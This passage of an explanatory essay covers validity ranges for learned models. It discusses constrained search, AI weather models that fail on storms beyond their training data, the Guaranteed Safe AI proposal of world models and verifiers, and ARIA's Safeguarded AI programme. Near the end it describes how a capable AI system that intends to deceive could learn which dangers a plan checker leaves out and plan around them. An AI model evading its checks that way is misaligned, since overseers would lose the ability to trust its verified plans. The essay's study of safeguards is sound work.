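Suppose y = x² is the load on a part that can bear 20, and a program uses the straight line fitted to that curve, y = 4x − 3.5, to find the largest x with an acceptable load. It would choose x = 5.875, where the line predicts a load of exactly 20 but the true load is 34.5. Limiting the search to the tested range would stop it at x = 3, where the load is 9. That is safe, but it rules out designs between 3 and about 4.5 that would also be safe.

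A search also undermines the usual way of sizing a margin, which assumes that the validation errors are representative. Tests spread evenly over the range do not represent the points a search selects, because it selects them partly because of their errors. Testing some of the designs the search proposes would give a better sample.

### Keeping a search near the data

*Obey validity limits of data-driven models* (Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues, 2020) builds the validity range into the search. Its method first looks for holes and separate clusters in the training data. It draws a circle around every data point, enlarges the circles step by step, and records which points join up and which gaps stay open. A gap that stays open for many steps is probably a real hole in the data.

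If the method finds a hole or a cluster, it trains a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary from examples of valid data alone. Otherwise it uses the convex hull of the data, like the coverage check on the rod bundle experiments. The search may then consider only inputs inside the chosen boundary. For the support vector machine, an input x is inside if

Σ αᵢ·exp(−γ·‖x − xᵢ‖²) ≥ ρ.

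The xᵢ are the training points on or outside the boundary, and αᵢ is the weight of each. Each point's contribution shrinks with its distance from x, at a rate set by γ, and x is within the range if the total reaches the threshold ρ. The method leaves a small share of the training points outside, at most about 3% in these tests, so that a few stray measurements do not enlarge the range.

Schweidtmann and colleagues tried both boundaries on eight sets of two-input data with different shapes. They calculated the true outputs from a known formula, trained a small neural network on each set, and searched for the input with the lowest predicted output. They ran no search without a boundary, so the results compare a loose limit with a tighter one. The table gives the five sets with the largest errors. The true values follow from the published errors and the known formula.

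| Shape of the data | Convex hull: predicted | Convex hull: true | Learned boundary: predicted | Learned boundary: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | −5.2 | 3.3 | −4.3 | −4.4 |
| Two circles | −5.1 | −1.5 | −4.8 | −4.8 |
| Box | −5.4 | −3.3 | −4.5 | −4.4 |
| Box with a hole | −6.4 | −4.7 | −4.8 | −4.1 |
| Circle with a hole | −5.0 | −4.6 | −4.6 | −4.6 |

With the convex hull, the true result was worse than the prediction in all five sets, as expected from a search for low predictions. The banana had the largest error, 8.52, because its hull includes the empty hollow between the two ends. The box has no hollow, but a few stray points stretched its hull into an area with little data.

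The tighter boundary gave a much better true result for the first three shapes. For the box with a hole, it gave a worse true result, and the prediction was still off by 0.70. In the other three sets, the errors were at most 0.14 with either boundary. In one of those sets, the tighter boundary excluded a region where the network was accurate, so the best prediction the search found was −3.8 instead of −4.2.

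The method's first step detects holes and clusters but not dents, and its results for the banana looked much like those for a plain box. The method as written would therefore have selected the convex hull for the banana, which produced the largest error in the study. Schweidtmann and colleagues acknowledge that the step identifies only some of the cases where the hull is inadequate. Using the learned boundary every time would be safer, and it required little computing time here, since each search took less than a second with their fastest formulation.

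They also tested the method on about 10,000 measurements from an Italian plant that recovers sulphur from refinery gases. Two networks predicted the concentrations of hydrogen sulphide and sulphur dioxide from 20 inputs, and the search looked for the air flow that would bring the two gases into the right proportion. It found a setting of 0.266 on the data's scale, at which the predicted proportion was almost exactly right. Shortly before, the plant had used settings between 0.17 and 0.20. Nobody could check whether the new setting would work, because the team had no physical model of the plant. The test therefore shows that the method is fast with 20 inputs, but not that it found a good setting.

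Other designers use a penalty that grows with distance from the training data. *Optimization with Trained Machine Learning Models Embedded* (Schweidtmann, Bongartz and Mitsos, 2022) describes this option. A penalty is more flexible than a firm boundary, but a large enough predicted gain can outweigh it. The largest predicted gains may themselves be errors, so a firm boundary is better when safety depends on the answer.

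### A weather model without the strongest storms

Weather forecasting has provided larger tests of whether a learned model of the physical world works beyond its data. For *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained versions of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on different selections of weather data from 1979 to 2015. From one version's training data, they removed every sample in which sea-level air pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger storms have lower pressure, so this removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 storms and, in total, a quarter of the data. For comparison, they removed the same amount of data at random from another version's training set but kept the strong storms.

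They then tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose pressures fell below 970 hPa. The versions trained on strong storms predicted these fairly well, though they made them somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong storms predicted pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa. When its forecast began in the middle of a strong storm, it predicted that the storm would weaken.

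Nothing in the output showed that these forecasts were wrong. The version without strong storms was about as accurate as the others for global weather, weaker storms and the paths of strong storms, so an ordinary accuracy score would not have revealed the problem. A physics check would not have separated the good model from the bad one either, because Sun and colleagues found that neither version's forecasts had the expected balance between wind and pressure near the centre of a storm.

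Another result shows why the range of each variable is a poor guide. The training data still contained many pressures below 988 hPa from storms outside the tropics, but these did not help because a different mechanism drives those storms. When the researchers instead removed the strong storms from only one ocean, the model could still forecast Category 5 storms there with some skill, having trained on similar storms in other oceans. In the western Pacific, it matched the fully trained model on 3 of 13 storms.

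A record rainstorm in Dubai in April 2024 fits the same pattern. It averaged 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours over the area around the city, where the previous maximum in the training data was 33. Five days ahead, two of three AI models predicted more than 50 millimetres. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, attribute this to similar and equally heavy storms elsewhere in the training data. They found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker storms.

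In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared several AI models with a leading physics-based one. Most of the AI models were more accurate overall, but the physics-based model was better for record heat, cold and wind at almost every forecast length. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to how far an event broke the record, as if their predictions had a soft upper limit.

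Later models have improved on some of these results. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 178 tropical cyclones. One AI model predicted storm locations better than the European physics-based system for about 90% of the 2025 storms that could be compared, but its forecast peak winds were still too weak. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a system that also trained on a dedicated cyclone database, and its intensity forecasts beat those of specialized models. The right training data can therefore correct learned models' tendency to underestimate strong storms.

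There is also some evidence of real extrapolation. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports that a model generated realistic storms longer and more intense than any left in its training data. This does not contradict the 2025 test, because generating a plausible extreme storm is easier than predicting when a particular storm will become extreme. But it suggests that the ability to extrapolate depends on the model and the task.

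### Checking plans against a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking AI systems in advance with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier tries to prove that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least to calculate an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

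Suppose an AI system plans which power stations will run tomorrow. The world model would predict the current in each transmission line for every level of demand it allows for, and the specification might require each line to stay below its rated capacity. If the verifier finds a proof, anyone can check it with a simple program, without understanding how the AI system produced its plan. But the proof accounts only for what is in the world model. If the model leaves out the effect of hot weather on the lines, a plan can have a correct proof and still overload them.

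Dalrymple and colleagues recognize this dependence. They write that a world model must represent its "domain of applicability" and the uncertainty of its parts, and that people should be able to audit it or monitor it while the system runs. They also warn that many learned models are confidently wrong in new situations.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from Level 0, where there is no explicit model, to Level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world and needs no model. A learned simulator that nobody can interpret is at Level 1, and FourCastNet would probably belong there. At Level 3, human experts have fully audited the model's account of cause and effect. At Level 4, someone has proved that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. For Level 4 models, they suggest that the specification should require the system to stay where the physical theories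 are known to be accurate. The verifier would then have to prove that the system stays within that validity range.

One objection is that the world may be too complex for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a guarantee can take the model's uncertainty into account. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe over n steps has a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n of being safe in reality. If ε is 1 in 1,000, this minimum is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000.

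The formula is sound, but someone has to establish ε. Tests can estimate it for plans that stay within the tested conditions and were chosen without regard to the model's errors. The estimate could be far too low for a plan that was found by search or that leads into untested conditions.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, an accurate world model must be possible. This is plausible, but the system can observe results and correct its course as it acts, so it may succeed with a rougher model than a verifier needs to approve the whole plan in advance. The system's own model may also be impossible to audit.

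Their last reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage, and engineers print a range beside a formula for the same reason. But an explicit limit does not stop people from relying on a result outside it, as happened with Crater.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI systems within agreed limits in a particular application. ARIA (2024) gave balancing electricity grids and optimizing clinical trials as examples.

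ARIA has since cancelled the part of the programme in which a dedicated team would train specialized AI models, and moved the £18 million for it to software tools for mathematical modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving so quickly that such a team no longer seemed worthwhile. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's updated thesis from May 2026, Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time.

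The first application is now cybersecurity. In December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page invited teams to build critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties, "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". A separate team attacks each finished system. A validity range is much easier to state here than for a power grid or a clinical trial, because people designed the computer that runs the software and can describe it precisely.

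Physical systems are still a goal of the programme, which ends in 2027. Ammann lists energy, transport and medical devices as later applications. One possible design combines a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a proof that covers all three together. The monitor would check whether incoming observations are consistent with the mathematical model of the environment, so it could detect that the model had stopped being valid even if the plan's inputs had all looked normal.

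### Six steps from engineering practice

The table lists engineering practices that could apply to a world model and separates what researchers have proposed from what is only inferred from the earlier cases.

| Practice | Engineering example | Status for learned models and plan checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the range with the model | NuScale's approved limits | Proposed by Dalrymple and colleagues; publishing the test data as well is an inference |
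| Check inputs jointly | The NRC's plots of two and three inputs | Proposed by Schweidtmann and colleagues for learned models; using it for plans is an inference |
| Give no verdict outside the range | Reactor programs that stop with an error | Proposed in effect by Dalrymple and colleagues for models based on physics; otherwise an inference |
| Treat conservatism as lapsed outside the range | Crater | Inference |
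| Shrink the range after bad results | NuScale's removal of a weak region | Inference, though Ammann proposes the monitoring it would need |
| Widen the range only after new tests | AISC's limits on beam size | Inference |

A developer should publish the test conditions along with the model's limits, or let an independent reviewer see the conditions if they are confidential. Publishing only the limits would repeat the problem with the heat transfer formulas, whose printed ranges extend far beyond the known measurements. The stated range should cover the model's predictions about people and other AI systems as well as physical quantities.

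The Dubai storm shows why inputs need to be checked together. The wind and the humidity were each within the range previously recorded there, but together they carried more moisture into the area than any earlier event. A model checking a plan also has to check the conditions that each step would create. A plan can start in familiar conditions and leave them at the tenth step, making the model's predictions unreliable from that step on.

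A checker that gives no verdict outside its range needs a third answer besides "safe" and "unsafe". Adding a warning to an approval would not be enough, because a program that searches for approved plans will treat it like any other approval. The third answer must also not count as a small penalty that a better predicted outcome could offset. A plan that gets this answer should go to someone with another way of judging it, such as a physical test or a more detailed simulation.

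World models may well be conservative by design, since Dalrymple and colleagues want them to overestimate possible effects where feasible. Developers would confirm this with tests, but the results would hold only for the conditions tested. The AI weather models show that errors can grow in the unsafe direction. The more a heat or wind event exceeded the record, the more they underestimated it. Even if a plan checker has been too cautious within its range, it should not treat that as a reason to approve a plan outside that range.

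When a prediction is badly wrong, the quickest response is to remove nearby conditions from the validity range until someone finds the cause. NuScale did this before approval, at a reviewer's request. For a plan checker in daily use, a monitor could remove them automatically, and approvals that depended on those conditions would lapse.

New tests should reproduce the mechanism that matters in the new conditions. Strong storms in one ocean were useful evidence about strong storms in another, but low pressure in a different kind of storm was not. To extend a model from one electricity grid to another, a developer would likewise have to show that the same causes of failure dominate in both.

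An ASME subcommittee is working on a way to judge the credibility of machine-learned models that predict physical values. Its chair, Kaizer of the NRC, describes a proposal in *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*. It begins with basic statements that must be true of any credible model and asks whether each can reasonably be shown to hold. Kaizer wants to avoid a checklist based only on past mistakes because it could miss new kinds of error. The framework treats a physics-based model as a data-driven model about which people know more than the current data show, so the same questions apply to both. Many AI plans would affect the choices of people or other AI systems, which the framework does not cover.

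In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)*, Boring, Spielman and colleagues (2026) cover language models in the nuclear industry. They ask whether the data represent real use and call for periodic requalification after deployment, but do not require a stated validity range.

### Where the comparison is weak

A critical heat flux formula has about six known inputs. A plan may depend on thousands of quantities, some of which nobody has listed. Checking every pair of 1,000 inputs would take 499,500 plots, and Sun and colleagues note that joint measures of coverage are hard to apply to systems with very many inputs. A developer could reduce the number of inputs by modelling only what the specification needs, but would have to judge that each omitted quantity does not matter.

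San Onofre's designers got that judgment wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include every future effect relevant to the specification, and checking the inputs cannot establish that it does. A design team might overlook a mechanism by accident. But a capable AI system searching for plans that score well could find the same omission repeatedly, without intending to deceive anyone, because ignoring a danger often makes a plan look better.

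An AI system that does intend to deceive would be worse because, if capable enough, it could learn which dangers the checker leaves out and plan around them. Engineering offers little experience with this, since steel beams do not change their behaviour to pass a test. The closest parallel is security, where testers look for gaps. ARIA follows that practice by using a separate team to attack its verified software.

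Carrying out a plan can also move conditions away from those in which the model was tested. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles safely. Other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, making the earlier record a poor guide. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations and advise developers to assume that conditions will shift. A range based on past tests could therefore shrink over time even if nobody changes the model.

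The strictest rule may also make the checker useless, because it would rarely give an answer and people who need one may start to bypass it. If each step of a plan has a 95% chance of being within the range, and the steps are independent, a 20-step plan has only a 36% chance of staying within it throughout. A strict rule would also reject many good predictions. It would have rejected about half of the rod bundle predictions described earlier, even though the learned models were still useful there. A local rule would have rejected the good forecasts for Dubai, and it would tend to exclude new solutions.

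### Narrow domains and declared limits

Some of these refusals can be avoided by giving the planning program the range, so that it can look for the best plan inside that range instead of submitting plans that the checker will reject. In the banana-shaped data, the search reached a true value of −4.4 with the tighter boundary and 3.3 with the looser one, so the restriction improved the result. Some methods for training AI agents similarly limit how much each update can change the agent's behaviour.

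A world model can also avoid predicting what it cannot predict well. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest representing people by a set of possible behaviours. The verifier must then show that the plan is safe for all of them. A model for a warehouse robot would need to predict only how fast a worker could move, not where the worker will walk. This makes the guarantee stronger but rules out more plans, because the robot must avoid every place the worker could reach.

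Narrow applications make the inputs and tests easier to manage. Engineers have built world models by hand for aircraft and self-driving car controllers, where the surroundings are known or controllable. A checker for one electricity grid could use decades of operating records and a fixed list of equipment. Such a narrow checker would not help with a general-purpose assistant, whose plans might involve any part of the economy. But Dalrymple and colleagues allow for different levels of rigour within one system, so the parts that control machinery could have proofs while people review the parts that depend on social behaviour.

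Developers of automated vehicles already declare limits of this kind. A vehicle's operational design domain lists the conditions its software can handle, such as types of road, speeds and weather. If the vehicle is about to leave those conditions, it has to hand control back to a driver or stop safely. Under European guidance on machine learning in aviation, developers should likewise define a learned component's operating conditions and monitor whether it stays within them.

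These limits are practical partly because a safe alternative exists. A car can usually pull over, and an aircraft can return control to simpler software or to a pilot. Some plans have no such alternative. If an AI system is halfway through reorganizing a hospital's drug supply when conditions leave the model's range, stopping could be as harmful as continuing. For such plans, the developer would need to design and test, before the plan begins, a safe way to stop at each stage.
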